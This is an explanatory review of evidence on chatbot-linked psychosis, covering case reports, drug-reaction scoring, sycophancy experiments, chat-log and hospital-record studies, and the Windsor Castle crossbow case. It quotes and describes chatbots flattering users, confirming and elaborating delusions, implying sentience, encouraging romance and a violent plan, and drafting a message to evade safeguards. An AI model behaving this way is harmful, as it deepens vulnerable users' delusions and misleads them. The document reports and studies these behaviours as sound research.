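During another sleepless night she gave the chatbot more details about her brother and encouraged it to use "magical realism energy." It gave some warnings, including that it could never replace him and that a full download of his consciousness was impossible. But it also produced a long list of traces he had left online, and described "digital resurrection tools" she could use to build an AI that sounded like him. As she became more convinced, it replied: "You're not crazy. You're not stuck. You're at the edge of something."

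Several hours later she was in a psychiatric hospital, agitated and speaking fast, believing that ChatGPT was testing her and that she could communicate with her brother. Doctors paused the methylphenidate, tapered the venlafaxine and tried three antipsychotics. Her delusions disappeared on the third, cariprazine, taken with a sedative for sleep, and she went home after seven days.

Her outpatient psychiatrist then stopped the cariprazine and restarted the other two drugs. Ms A went back to ChatGPT, named it Alfred after Batman's butler, and used it for a kind of therapy and for long conversations about a new relationship. Three months later, after poor sleep during air travel, she again believed that she was in touch with her brother, and also that ChatGPT was taking over her phone. She returned to hospital, took cariprazine again, and had no persistent delusions when she left three days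 later.

### Scoring the case like a drug reaction

Doctors face a similar problem when they suspect that a drug has harmed a particular patient. The standard questions in drug safety monitoring are whether the reaction followed the drug at a plausible interval, whether it faded when the patient stopped taking the drug, whether it returned when the patient started again, and whether something else could explain it. Hudon and Stip (2025), in *Delusional Experiences Emerging From AI Chatbot Interactions or “AI Psychosis”*, propose modelling the oversight of AI-related psychiatric events on this kind of monitoring.

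The 1981 Naranjo scale assigns points to the answers to the questions. A total of 9 or more means the drug "definitely" caused the reaction, 5 to 8 means it "probably" did, 1 to 4 means it "possibly" did, and 0 or less means the link is doubtful. An answer of "don't know" scores 0. The table applies six of the ten questions to Ms A, once with the chatbot as the suspect and once with her stimulant. The other four, about placebo, blood levels, dose and earlier reactions, score 0 for both.

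| Question | Points for yes / no | Chatbot | Methylphenidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Have earlier reports established this reaction? | +1 / 0 | 0 | +1 |
| Did it begin after the exposure? | +2 / −1 | +2 | +2 |
| Did it improve when the exposure stopped? | +1 / 0 | 0 or +1 | 0 or +1 |
| Did it return when the exposure resumed? | +2 / −1 | 0 or +2 | 0 or +2 |
| Could something else have caused it alone? | −1 / +2 | −1 | −1 |
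| Did objective evidence confirm it? | +1 / 0 | +1 | +1 |
| Total | | 2 to 5 | 3 to 6 |

The chatbot scores between "possible" and the bottom of "probable." The stimulant scores slightly higher because doctors have known for decades that stimulants can cause psychosis. Even the chatbot's two points for timing are open to doubt, because the idea of a digital brother she was "supposed to find" may already have been a symptom when Ms A first asked about him. An assessor who thought so could lower the chatbot's total to −1.

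The World Health Organization and the Uppsala Monitoring Centre use a system (WHO-UMC) with verbal categories instead of points. An assessor can call a link "certain" or "probable" only if other diseases and drugs are unlikely explanations. A link is "possible" if the timing is reasonable, even if other causes could explain the event equally well. In Ms A's case, the chatbot and the stimulant are both "possible" causes.

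The relapse can't be attributed to the chatbot alone, although at first sight it is the strongest evidence against it. Augustin and colleagues summarise the case as a relapse on re-engaging with the chatbot after stopping antipsychotics. By then the patient had also restarted a stimulant and an antidepressant (a kind of drug that can itself set off mania) and lost sleep again.

ChatGPT had also moved her to a newer model, GPT-5, which she found "much harder to manipulate", and Pierre and colleagues write that her second set of delusions arose largely without the chatbot's encouragement. If its validation had been essential the first time, it's odd that she relapsed with so little of it. Pierre and colleagues accept that this supports a more coincidental role for chatbots, and they suggest a diagnosis of either brief psychotic disorder or mania fuelled by lack of sleep.

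They still conclude from the logs that the chatbot helped her first delusions to form, which seems fair. The replies gave her material for the belief and reassured her about it as she was losing touch with reality. The logs can't show whether, after so little sleep, she would have become psychotic that week about something else.

The scales are limited here because people choose when to talk to a chatbot, and may do it more because they are getting ill, whereas in drug monitoring a doctor often decides when a patient stops and restarts. Psychotic and manic episodes also come and go on their own, so improvement after stopping is weaker evidence of causation than it would be for a rash. This problem is worst in amplifier cases, where the illness was already fluctuating before the person used the chatbot.

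### Cases with other complications

*First Episode Mania with Delusions of Grandeur and Reference* (Østergaard, 2026) describes what looks more like a trigger case. Søren Dinesen Østergaard, a Danish psychiatrist, had suggested in 2023 that chatbots might feed delusions in people prone to psychosis. His patient was a man in his twenties with no personal or family history of mental illness, who started using ChatGPT intensively for his master's thesis and moved on to deeply personal subjects.

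Over eight weeks the man developed severe mania. He believed he belonged to an international resistance movement and had found a way to predict the stock market that would protect Europe from the tariffs the United States imposed in April 2025. ChatGPT consistently reinforced these beliefs. He contacted several politicians and then voluntarily entered a psychiatric ward, where staff gave him sedatives against his will. Doctors found no drug use or physical illness. His symptoms faded after he left, and seven months later he was well and working full time.

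This removes several of the doubts about Ms A, but bipolar disorder remains a major rival explanation. It often first appears in people's twenties, sometimes without any family history, and an episode of mania usually ends eventually whether or not anyone removes a cause. An assessor using the Naranjo scale would have to decide whether a spontaneous first episode counts as "something else", and the answer changes the total by three points. Seven good months are also too few to rule out bipolar disorder, since episodes can be years apart. Østergaard concludes that the case supports the notion that chatbots can lead to severe delusions, and one patient can't support a much stronger claim.

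Other cases show why doctors need to check for physical and drug-related causes even when the chat log seems to implicate the AI. *Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) reports the case of a 13-year-old girl whose parents found thousands of messages from the preceding three months, including replies suggesting that she had supernatural powers. She had delusions of grandeur and heard the voices of ancestors and politicians. But she also had a fever, a racing heart, fluctuating confusion and a week of total insomnia, which can point to a physical illness affecting the brain, and doctors investigated her physical health extensively.

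*Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (2026) describes an amplifier case without using the term. The clinicians saw the chatbot as one of several interacting factors behind the patient's behaviour, engagement with treatment and worsening mental state, but not as the primary cause. They could judge this because they already had a good explanation for how the illness began.

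### How a chatbot could make a belief stronger

Amplification needs some process by which talking to a chatbot makes an existing belief worse. Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2026), in *Technological folie à deux*, propose a feedback loop. (*Folie à deux* is an old psychiatric term for two people who share and reinforce the same delusion.)

The loop might begin when a user voices a suspicion. Chatbots are prone to sycophancy, a tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy, partly because developers train them on human ratings and people tend to rate agreement highly. The user takes the chatbot's agreement as independent confirmation, grows surer and states the suspicion more strongly. The chatbot then generates its next reply from text that includes the stronger version. If the user also withdraws from friends, fewer people are around to disagree.

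Dohnány and colleagues tested this in 300 simulated conversations in which GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, played both user and chatbot. The simulated users varied in paranoia, but all opened with a worry that their team had deliberately left them out of lunch. The chatbot had one of six personas, ranging from inquisitive to paranoia-reinforcing. Each pairing of user and persona ran for ten conversations of ten turns, and another copy of the model rated every message for paranoia from 1 to 10.

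The researchers then checked whether paranoia in one side's message predicted paranoia in the other side's next message, after allowing for the pairing, the point in the conversation and each side's own earlier ratings. It did in both directions, with a coefficient of 0.45 from user to chatbot and 0.37 from chatbot to user.

The product of these numbers is about 0.17, so a one-point rise in the user's paranoia comes back through the chatbot as a rise of about a sixth of a point. That alone doesn't imply a runaway spiral. In a simple linear version of the loop, where the user and the chatbot each also carry over a fixed fraction of their own previous paranoia, the ratings keep climbing only if that fraction is above about 0.59, and otherwise the rise dies away.

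The results also depend heavily on the set-up. Dohnány and colleagues assigned the personas because they thought long conversations might plausibly produce such behaviour, so the simulation can't show how often real chatbots come to behave that way. They concede that simulated users reveal little about human thinking. A language model picks up the tone of the text it is given, so two copies of one model might well drift together even if people do not. Because the simulated users were instructed to be paranoid, the simulation covers amplification but has no equivalent of a healthy person falling ill.

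Ten turns is also short compared with the conversations in reported cases. *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026) simulated 30 days of emerging psychosis with 15 models and found four distinct patterns of model behaviour over time, each with its own mechanism of potential harm. This makes it less likely that chatbots have a single effect, although the patients were again simulated.

### Validation in real conversations

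*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examines real use through 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, from one week in December 2025. Two of the paper's four authors work at Anthropic. To protect privacy, AI models read the conversations. A small model screened out irrelevant ones, such as those that were purely technical, and a larger model rated the rest on a four-step scale from "none" to "severe." More than 95% of the larger model's ratings were within one step of a human's.

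One of the ratings was for "reality distortion potential", meaning that a conversation could lead the user to false beliefs. Severe cases, in which the AI confirms a delusion or supplies fabricated information, made up 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that users had actually adopted a distorted belief, such as acting on it, and found them in 0.048% of conversations. They consider this a lower bound, since people who act on a false belief may never return to mention it.

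The details fit amplification better than triggering. The most common mechanism was sycophantic validation of what users already believed, ahead of outright invention. Users typically sought confirmation and built on it, and most of the patterns escalated during the conversation. In one group of conversations, people began by suspecting that someone was watching them and arrived at elaborate accounts of organised stalking over 30 to 50 or more exchanges. Claude's replies included phrases such as "CONFIRMED" and "SMOKING GUN." Augustin and colleagues call this kind of escalation an "amplification spiral."

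However, the researchers saw only single conversations and knew nothing about the user's medical history or life before or after. A person whose suspicion appears in the first message may have held it for ten years or picked it up from another chatbot the night before. Also, most false beliefs aren't delusions, so the 0.048% figure is not a rate of psychosis.

The paper also uses the phrase "amplifying factors", which readers could mistake for cases where the AI was an amplifier. The phrase refers to features of the user or the relationship, such as emotional attachment to the AI or being in a crisis. Distortion was more common when these factors were stronger. This may be because Claude influenced vulnerable users more, or because those users brought more distorted beliefs with them. About 1 conversation in 300 showed severe vulnerability.

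Experiments can separate these explanations by randomly assigning people to an agreeable chatbot. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* reports three experiments with 3,285 people and four political topics. Brief conversations with a sycophantic chatbot made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, while a disagreeable chatbot had the opposite effect. People preferred the sycophantic chatbot and thought it was unbiased. The one-sided facts it presented caused the effect on attitudes, while its validation mainly made the conversation more enjoyable.

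*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee et al., 2026) reports a similar finding for personal disputes. In experiments with 2,405 people, a single interaction with a sycophantic AI made participants more convinced that they were in the right and less willing to repair the relationship.

Not every experiment has found that AI amplifies users' leanings. In one study of 1,500 people, whose abstract Human Progress reprinted, AI advice moved people away from their initial leanings on average, across 30 kinds of decision. Most of the experts the researchers surveyed had predicted the reverse. The AI was measurably sycophantic and favoured considerations on the user's side. It may have had this effect because it still mentioned points on the other side, which would fit the finding that one-sided facts drive attitudes more than flattery does. If so, a developer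 who removed the compliments but left the selective facts would fix the less important part of the problem.

The experiments make it plausible that a chatbot can strengthen a belief someone already holds. But they measured ordinary opinions after short conversations, and a delusion is by definition much harder to shift in either direction. Researchers could not ethically test the effect on delusions by giving people with early psychosis a sycophantic chatbot.

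### What psychiatric records add

To look for harm from chatbots, Østergaard's group searched the medical records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients in one region of Denmark for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and common misspellings, and two assessors read the matching notes. Aarhus University's *New research* reports that chatbot use seemed to have had negative consequences for the mental illness of 38 patients. Delusions were the most common problem, affecting 11 patients, and others had suicidal thoughts or eating disorders. The notes also described 32 patients who used chatbots in ways that seemed constructive, for example to understand their symptoms or to feel less lonely.

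The count is probably too low, because staff did not routinely ask about chatbots. Østergaard calls it "the tip of the iceberg." Mentions of harmful use rose over time, but he attributes part of the increase to staff becoming more aware of the technology. The researchers say the study does not demonstrate a causal link, since nobody knows how these patients would have fared without a chatbot. The study provides much more evidence about possible amplifiers than about triggers, because all the patients were already receiving psychiatric care.

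In a study at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee, published in October 2026, Bergson and colleagues applied the four roles to patient records. They searched the records of 215,712 patients from December 2022 to April 2026 and kept only patients with a diagnosed psychotic disorder. Chatbot use had apparently worsened psychosis in 28 of these patients. The coders classed 18 as amplifier cases, 6 as object cases (the AI as target of the belief) and 3 as catalyst cases. They classed none as coauthor cases, and one patient fitted no role. The coders agreed on 83.3% of labels, not corrected for chance.

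Seventeen of the 28 were in their first psychotic episode, a much higher share than among patients who used chatbots only for neutral purposes such as finding recipes (3 of 17) or those who had delusions about AI but no documented chatbot use (8 of 28). But the coders labelled only three people as catalyst cases, so at least 14 of the 17 were having a first episode that the coders did not think the chatbot had started.

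The most natural reading is that symptoms were already emerging when the chatbot made them worse, and Bergson and colleagues suggest that early psychosis may be a particularly vulnerable time. But on that reading, the balance between trigger and amplifier depends on how the coders judged a few undocumented weeks. Under the *Gazette*'s definition, in which an amplifier acts on someone with a documented history of psychosis or delusions, many of those 14 would not qualify as amplifier cases. They wouldn't automatically become trigger cases either, and might have no label.

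The study also can't test whether chatbots worsen psychosis, because the team selected patients whose notes described chatbot use that worsened it. To test that, researchers would need to compare how people who became psychotic had used chatbots before they fell ill with how similar people who did not become psychotic used them. Of the 28 cases, 24 came after the release of GPT-4o, a notably sycophantic model, in May 2024, but over the same period far more people began using chatbots and clinicians heard far more about them, which could also explain the timing.

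### Why 0.07% of users is not evidence of triggering

The most widely quoted number on the subject comes from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), which estimates that about 0.07% of users active in a given week show possible signs of a mental health emergency related to psychosis or mania. ChatGPT had over 800 million weekly users at the time, so Augustin and colleagues put the total at about half a million people.

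To learn anything about triggering from this, one would need to know what share of similar people would show such signs in a week without ChatGPT. If that figure were 0.02%, there would be an excess to explain. If it were 0.07% or higher, there would be no visible excess, although ChatGPT could still have harmed some users while helping others. Any product with hundreds of millions of users will have many who are psychotic for unrelated reasons.

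A comparison rate would still not separate triggering from amplification, because the share of people who are ill in a given week depends on both how many fall ill and how long they stay ill. A chatbot that doubled the length of every episode without causing any would raise the weekly figure as much as one that doubled the number of new cases. To tell the two apart, OpenAI would have to count new illnesses among people who were well when they started using the product.

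Detection errors can also inflate the count. OpenAI warns that it has to accept some false positives to find a useful share of the real cases, and compares this to testing for a rare disease. When real cases are rare, even a low false-positive rate can make most flags false alarms. As a hypothetical example, suppose that 10 users in every 100,000 have a real emergency and the system finds 9 of them. If it also wrongly flags 6 in every 10,000 of the others, that adds about 60 people. The system then flags 69 in 100,000, or about 0.07%, and 87% of those flags are false alarms.

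Other studies have produced figures similar to OpenAI's, but the resemblance is a coincidence and is not evidence for any of the figures. Bergson and colleagues write that their estimate, 0.013% of patients, "converges" with OpenAI's numbers, which include 0.01% of messages. In the Danish study, 38 out of 54,000 patients is also 0.07%. But the hospital studies counted psychiatric patients over several years, using notes that clinicians happened to write, while OpenAI counted users and messages in the general public.

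### How rare is a true trigger?

Torous says he is comfortable calling AI as a catalyst of psychosis "very rare" because patients are not arriving at hospitals saying that AI caused their illness. The three catalyst cases at Vanderbilt also suggest that it is rare. Neither observation is strong evidence of the true number, because patients rarely blame the source of a delusion while they are having it, and clinicians often don't ask.

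A "very rare" harm can still be a serious problem. Suppose that chatbots trigger one psychotic illness a year per 100,000 users. A hospital serving a million users would see ten extra patients a year, and its psychiatrists could easily miss the increase. There would be 8,000 extra patients a year among 800 million users.

A more basic objection is that cause and effect may run the other way. Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, consider it equally plausible that existing or unrecognised symptoms drive people to heavy chatbot use, which then makes the symptoms worse. Because the family notices the chatbot before the illness, the chatbot would appear to have triggered it.

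Under this reversal, the chatbot still contributes to the harm, but as an amplifier rather than a trigger. Avoiding it could at most have made the episode milder or shorter.

Someone with a clean medical record may still have had an undiagnosed illness, which raises a similar doubt, but sceptics can push this argument too far. Pierre and colleagues' risk factors include a willingness to suspend disbelief and a taste for meaningless statements that sound profound. If such common traits count as a pre-existing condition, almost nobody was "previously healthy", and the trigger category is empty by definition. Epidemiologists would expect everyone a chatbot made ill to have had some susceptibility, because causes work in combination. Torous himself thinks that staying up all night with an AI and avoiding other people can push someone with a genetic predisposition into psychosis. If that person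 had never been psychotic and otherwise would not have been for years, it is reasonable to call the chatbot a trigger.

The practical approach is to study people before they fall ill. Hudon and Stip suggest tracking hours of use, night-time use and emotional intensity alongside vulnerabilities such as trauma and poor sleep, to see whether heavier use is riskier for vulnerable people. With dated chat logs and sleep records, researchers could also check whether chatbot use or sleep changed first.

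A clinician treating one patient has to act on less evidence. *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a 19-year-old who believed that coded messages in online media were guiding him on a mission. He was already receiving an antipsychotic for a first episode of psychosis when his time online grew from a few hours of games and social media to most evenings alone with an AI. After six weeks of treatment he had improved only a little. The chatbot did not start his illness, but it could have been holding back his recovery, or he could have turned to it because the drug wasn't working. If he agreed to give up the evening conversations while his dose stayed the same, his doctors would have a better test of the chatbot's effect than Ms A's relapse provided.

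## AI as co-creator of the harm

Even if the 19-year-old recovered faster without his evening conversations, his doctors wouldn't know whether any part of his mission had come from the chatbot unless someone read the conversations.

An AI system is a co-creator when it supplies part of the harmful story or plan. Much of the evidence is therefore in the chat log, which records who introduced each idea and when, but doesn't show whether the harm would have happened without the system's contribution.

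### Restating, extending and building

Co-creation usually starts with an idea from the user. The model restates it, often more fluently, and adds something. The user accepts the addition and builds on it, so the next reply starts from a larger idea than the last one did.

The model can also introduce the ideas or text that the user then develops. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis et al., 2026) describes a user who asked a chatbot for mind-blowing insights about philosophy and reality. Its answers became less and less grounded and eventually included a new framework for physics, "Stillness Wave Theory", which the user went on to develop with it. Another user asked for a ritual message that would preserve the chatbot's personality despite its safeguards. The chatbot wrote one, and the user pasted it into many conversations and kept revising it.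 The chatbot then treated its own text as evidence, telling the user that the message had caused "emergent behavior."

Someone who thinks the television is sending them messages is watching the same broadcast as everyone else and supplies all of the personal meaning. Torous told the Harvard Gazette that he can convincingly explain to a patient that the TV isn't talking to them, because it is a one-way medium. As Carlbring and Andersson (2025) write in *AI psychosis is not a new threat*, "Books and films do not converse." A chatbot does reply, so a psychiatrist can't use this explanation with a patient whose delusion involves one. Augustin and colleagues place social media in between, since an algorithm chooses what each user sees but doesn't write it.

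Co-creation also involves more than agreement. In one case that Augustin and colleagues take from news reports, a man asked ChatGPT to check a Chinese food receipt for hidden messages. ChatGPT agreed with him, saying "Great eye", then claimed to find references to his mother, his ex-girlfriend, intelligence agencies and an ancient demonic sigil. The man had supplied the suspicion and may have mentioned some of these people before, but the chatbot connected them to the receipt.

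### Three mechanisms and a hypothesis

Augustin and colleagues propose that three features of chatbots combine to produce exchanges like this. Linguistic alignment means that the chatbot adapts to the user's wording and sentence structure. Hyperpersonalized generation, a term they introduce, means that it produces new content from the user's own ideas, history and concerns. They use "sycophancy" in a narrower sense than usual, to mean validating the user without challenge. These features can occur separately, since a reply could copy the user's style while disagreeing with everything the user said.

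Researchers have measured linguistic alignment directly, though not in people with delusions. Blevins and colleagues, whose work Augustin and colleagues review, had 16 language models continue existing dialogues and found that the models adapted to their partner's message length, use of names and use of small grammatical words. Chen and colleagues studied 1,319 conversations with GPT-4o and found that the model adapted mainly to the user's first message, while users gradually drifted towards the model's language. Nobody has yet shown that closer matching makes a delusion more likely.

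The evidence for hyperpersonalized generation comes mostly from single cases like the receipt. When the same man's mother got angry at him for switching off a printer they shared, ChatGPT reportedly suggested that her response was typical of "someone protecting a surveillance asset." Augustin and colleagues think it matters that chatbots have no natural stopping point, whereas a friend would get tired or irritated. News reports can't show how often chatbots give such replies, or whether users who receive them end up worse off than those who don't.

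Sycophancy has the most evidence, including the experiments on political attitudes and personal disputes. Dubois and colleagues suggest that models agree more when users state a belief with certainty and in the first person. If so, "I know they're watching me" would get more agreement than "Could someone be watching me?", and models would disagree less and less as a user became more convinced.

Augustin and colleagues call the combination of all three an "amplification spiral", a phrase they borrowed from people who have been through it. They present it as a hypothesis. Each part has some support from its own field, but nobody has shown that the parts work together in people who develop delusions. Most research on the subject is at a similar stage. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* included seven articles on AI psychosis, of which six were conceptual and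 the seventh tested chatbots on invented cases.

To test the hypothesis, researchers would have to vary the three features separately, for example with a chatbot that matches the user's style and develops their ideas but also questions them. If style matching made no difference under any conditions, it wouldn't belong in the spiral. Augustin and colleagues suspect that sycophancy matters most. The experiments on political attitudes, in which one-sided facts mattered more than validation, give some reason to doubt this, at least for sycophancy in their narrow sense.

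### What 19 people's chat logs contain

The best evidence about real conversations comes from Moore and colleagues, who analysed 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations. Between September 2025 and January 2026, they surveyed people who felt that a chatbot had harmed them psychologically and asked for their chat logs. They advertised through a private social media site, public announcements and word of mouth. Journalists referred some participants, and more logs came from the Human Line Project, a support organisation for people with such experiences. The researchers excluded logs that weren't in English, that they couldn't process or that showed no apparent sign of delusions. This left 19 people, one of whom accounts for 31% of the messages.

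After reading samples of the logs, the team wrote 28 codes for things a message might do, such as endorsing a delusion. Google's Gemini 3 Flash read each message with the three before it and scored how well each code fit. To check the results, human raters coded 560 messages without seeing the model's answers. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, the model's agreement with the majority of raters was 0.57, and the raters' agreement with each other was 0.61.

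The table shows some of the main rates, averaged across participants. The last column shows how many of the messages the model flagged in the check also got that code from most of the human raters.

| Code | Share of that side's messages | Flags the raters confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot affirms or encourages the user | 65.0% | 15 of 18 |
| Chatbot attributes grand significance to the user or the chat | 37.5% | 4 of 13 |
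| Chatbot restates what the user said | 36.3% | 3 of 9 |
| Chatbot endorses a delusion | 29.4% | 9 of 12 |
| Chatbot implies that it is sentient | 21.2% | 13 of 14 |
| User endorses a delusion | 15.5% | 8 of 12 |

Some of these rates are much more trustworthy than others. The raters confirmed nearly all of the model's flags for a chatbot implying it was sentient, but rejected most of its flags for grand significance. If the model was wrong as often in the full set of logs, the true rate for grand significance would be about 12% instead of 37.5%, although 13 messages are far too few to establish this.

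The chatbots endorsed delusions about twice as often as the users did. This could be because the chatbots supplied some of the delusional content, or because their messages were longer and so had more room for a matching sentence. The code doesn't separate repeating a user's delusion from adding to it, so the rates can't show how much of any belief came from the chatbot. From their own reading of the logs, Moore and colleagues describe a common pattern in which the chatbot rephrased and extrapolated from what the user had said, then told the user that they were unique and that their ideas had grand implications. In one log, the user came to believe that they could see into the future, on the basis of the chatbot's mistaken explanation of some physics, and decided to notify space agencies.

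Moore and colleagues also found that when the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long as it was after other messages at the same relative point. When the chatbot implied that it was sentient, the rest was more than 50% longer.

The method can't show that these messages keep people talking, because it compares messages at the same relative point in conversations of different lengths. A message halfway through a 1,000-message conversation has about 500 messages after it, while one halfway through a 20-message conversation has about 10. The comparison therefore mostly shows which kinds of message are more common in long conversations. Romance may prolong a conversation, or people who talk for hours may be more likely to bring up romance. Moore and colleagues accept that the topics could either promote heavy use or result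 from it.

These rates don't apply to chatbot users in general, because the sample included only people who felt harmed and whose logs showed signs of delusions. The study also has no comparison group, so it can't show whether chatbots affirm these users more than other users. Sharma and colleagues found that severe reality distortion potential was rare in the unselected conversations they examined.

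The Vanderbilt hospital study covered a known population of patients but relied on clinical notes, which may be why its coders found no coauthor cases. Clinicians rarely see a patient's chat log and have little reason to record whether the patient or the chatbot first raised an idea.

### How a model keeps its own additions going

A companion study, *The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026), examined who influences whom. It used logs from 19 users, with almost the same number of messages as the study it accompanies, and recorded only whether each message endorsed a delusion. In its statistical model, every delusional message makes later ones more likely, and this effect fades with each turn. The study estimated how strong the effect was and how long it lasted along four paths: user to chatbot, chatbot to user, and each side to its own later messages.

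A user's delusional message had a strong effect on the chatbot, but that effect halved in less than half a turn. The chatbot's effect on the user was weaker at first but lasted longer, and after about two turns it was the larger of the two. The effect of the chatbot's messages on its own later messages lasted longer still, with a half-life of 2.5 turns. Because the effects of successive messages add up, this became the largest effect overall. Its average strength corresponds to roughly tripling the odds that the chatbot's next message would endorse a delusion, while each of the other effects raised the odds by less than half on average.

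A model generates each reply from text that includes its own earlier replies. Once "Stillness Wave Theory" is in the conversation, the model has to be consistent with it, whoever introduced it. Mehta and colleagues therefore recommend testing both whether a chatbot avoids endorsing a delusion and whether it can recover after endorsing one.

Mehta and colleagues also found that their model predicted the messages significantly better when it allowed the chatbot to influence the user, and they take this as support for a two-way loop. This is weaker evidence than an experiment would provide. If a user spends a bad night on one delusional subject, each side's messages will help to predict the other's, even if the user would have held the belief just as firmly with no chatbot. Mehta and colleagues acknowledge that unmeasured causes like this could mislead them.

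Part of the counterfactual can be tested without risk to anyone. *DelusionEval* (2026) took real conversation histories from 18 users who reported delusional spirals, gave them to other models and compared the new replies with the originals. It found that contemporary chatbots still behave in ways typical of these spirals. A test like this can show what a different model would have written next, but not how the user would have responded.

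### Twenty cases from the press

News reports provide further cases. In a 2026 paper in *The Lancet Psychiatry*, Hamilton Morrin and colleagues collected 20 of them. Morrin is a psychiatrist at King's College London who proposed the spiral hypothesis with two others. According to Augustin and colleagues' summary, spiritual awakening, AI sentience and romantic attachment recur across the cases. *Delusions by design?* (Morrin, Nicholls and colleagues, 2026), an earlier version of the paper with about 15 cases, notes that people often began with practical tasks and ended in fixation.

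The group's later paper, *Playing with the dials of belief* (Morrin, Nicholls and colleagues, 2026), adds that hallucinations and disorganised thinking were uncommon in these cases. In the typical case it describes, a delusion forms or strengthens within a relationship with a chatbot, without the wider symptoms of schizophrenia. This would suit the co-creator role well, but journalists have good reason to describe a strange belief and much less reason to mention disorganised speech, so the other symptoms may have been present and gone unreported. Morrin, Nicholls and colleagues regard the chatbot in most cases as a "precipitating, perpetuating or contextual factor" and not as the only cause.

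The series can't independently confirm the chat-log study because the two samples may include some of the same people. Some of Moore and colleagues' participants had appeared in prominent news stories.

### What the chatbot added at Windsor Castle

The best-documented case is Jaswant Singh Chail's attempt to kill the Queen, which Torous uses as an example of the coauthor role. *Sentencing Remarks of Mr Justice Hilliard* (2023) sets out the evidence in detail, including extracts from Chail's conversations with Sarai, the companion he created on Replika.

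Chail had formed most of his plan before he started using the chatbot. He told a psychiatrist that he had conceived it in early 2021, and around that time he applied to the Ministry of Defence Police and the Grenadier Guards, partly to get closer to the royal family. In September he searched online for "Sandringham Christmas." He looked for a gun on the dark web, and on 9 November he bought the crossbow. He joined Replika on 2 December, 23 days before he entered the castle grounds.

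Much of what the chatbot then contributed was reassurance. On 13 December Chail asked whether he was mad, delusional or insecure, and it said it didn't think so. On 22 December he asked whether he could go after his target earlier than planned, and it told him that would be all right. Chail also wrote in his journal that the chatbot had told him his target would be at a castle. This is the closest thing to practical help in the record, but the judge didn't quote the message, so it is unclear whether the chatbot mentioned the castle first or was agreeing with something Chail had said.

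The chatbot had a larger part in the romance. It suggested romantic role play on 9 December, and on 19 December it told Chail that their love was real. Chail himself brought up meeting after death, and on the eve of the attempt the chatbot agreed that they would be united. He later told a psychiatrist that being united with Sarai in the afterlife was quite a big motivation. So the chatbot had helped to create the partner he expected to join after death.

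The chatbot also gave Chail a reason to stop. On 11 December, when he said he would probably die, it replied that it wanted to prevent that and that his purpose was to live. Chail told police that he remembered this while hiding in the castle grounds, realised he was not a killer, and walked up to the officers. Hilliard accepted that this was why he abandoned the plan.

Two of the psychiatrists who gave evidence thought the chatbot had probably encouraged Chail, though both were cautious. One wrote that he would have been particularly vulnerable to the encouragement it appeared to have given. The other, who didn't think Chail was psychotic, wrote that its supportive programming "may have served to bolster and reinforce" his intentions. On this evidence, the chatbot amplified the assassination plan and co-created the love story that made dying more attractive, so Torous's label fits the love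 story much better than the plan.

Nobody knows what Chail would have done without the chatbot. He already had a weapon and a target, and he described three imagined men who also told him he was on the right path. He might have gone to Windsor anyway, perhaps on a different day. Without the promise of a reunion, he might have lost his nerve at home, or reached the castle with nothing to make him turn back. The judge didn't have to choose between these possibilities, because his task was to decide how responsible Chail was and what sentence to pass.

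### Co-creation without a delusion

A system can help create a harm even when nobody involved is losing touch with reality. In a hypothetical case, a fraudster asks a model to draft a letter from a bank. The first draft is polite and vague. The fraudster asks for something more convincing, and the model adds a case reference number and a 24-hour deadline. The fraudster likes the deadline and asks for a follow-up text message that mentions it. By the third exchange, the scheme has features the fraudster didn't think of.

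A man might ask a chatbot to organise his mother's tablets into a weekly chart, and the chatbot might list one of them twice a day when the label says once. If he then asks it to move the evening tablets to dinner time, and later to add a new prescription, each version could repeat the doubled dose, which could put his mother in hospital. Mehta and colleagues measured the same persistence in delusional conversations.

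The two invented examples need different remedies. The fraudster knows the letter is false, so a more accurate model would not help. Either the developer has to get the model to refuse, or the bank has to catch the fraud. The son would be horrified to learn of the mistake, so he needs a model that checks its chart against the labels. A refusal would only send him back to making the chart by hand.

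In one real case, a patient became psychotic after taking sodium bromide at a chatbot's suggestion. The chatbot contributed an essential part of the harm, but the psychosis came from the bromide rather than from a story the patient and chatbot had built up together. If the suggestion came in a single reply, the case would also fall outside the definition of a co-creator, which requires repeated exchanges. That seems a weakness in the definition, at least for harms outside psychiatry, which a single bad instruction can cause.

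### When does a tool become a co-creator?

A language model that helps write a fraudulent letter is harder to classify than a word processor, which nobody would call a co-creator. The number of words the model wrote is a poor measure of its role, because a fraudster could supply every idea in the letter and have the model write all of the sentences.

A more useful test is whether the model introduced something that the user then used and that helped make the result harmful. By this test, a model that corrects the spelling in the bank letter is a tool, while one that comes up with the deadline is a co-creator. Under US internet law, courts similarly ask whether a website made a "material contribution" to what makes content unlawful.

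A harm can meet the test even if it would have happened without the model. The fraudster could have found the deadline trick in old scam letters, in which case the model took part in the fraud but gave the fraudster little uplift, meaning extra ability to cause harm. The bullet in Greenland and Robins's trench example likewise caused a death that would have happened anyway. An investigator can therefore establish co-creation from a transcript without knowing whether removing the AI would have prevented the harm.

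A developer could reasonably argue that a model asked to write the bank letter is only a tool, because the fraudster knows exactly what he is getting. The argument is much weaker when the user can't tell that the answer is wrong, even though these users often give instructions too. Among Moore and colleagues' participants, the user with the wave theory wanted mind-blowing insights, and another told the chatbot to disregard reality. But someone who asks for an insight into physics is not asking for a false one.

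The hardest cases to classify are those where the user's understanding changes partway through. One participant began by using a chatbot to write fiction and ended up believing it was a sentient version of one of the characters. If that character declared that she was alive, the line would be ordinary output from a writing tool in the first week but part of a delusion some weeks later. A coder could not choose between the labels from that line alone and would need to read what the user wrote next.

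## AI as the target of a belief, and whether the four roles form one scale

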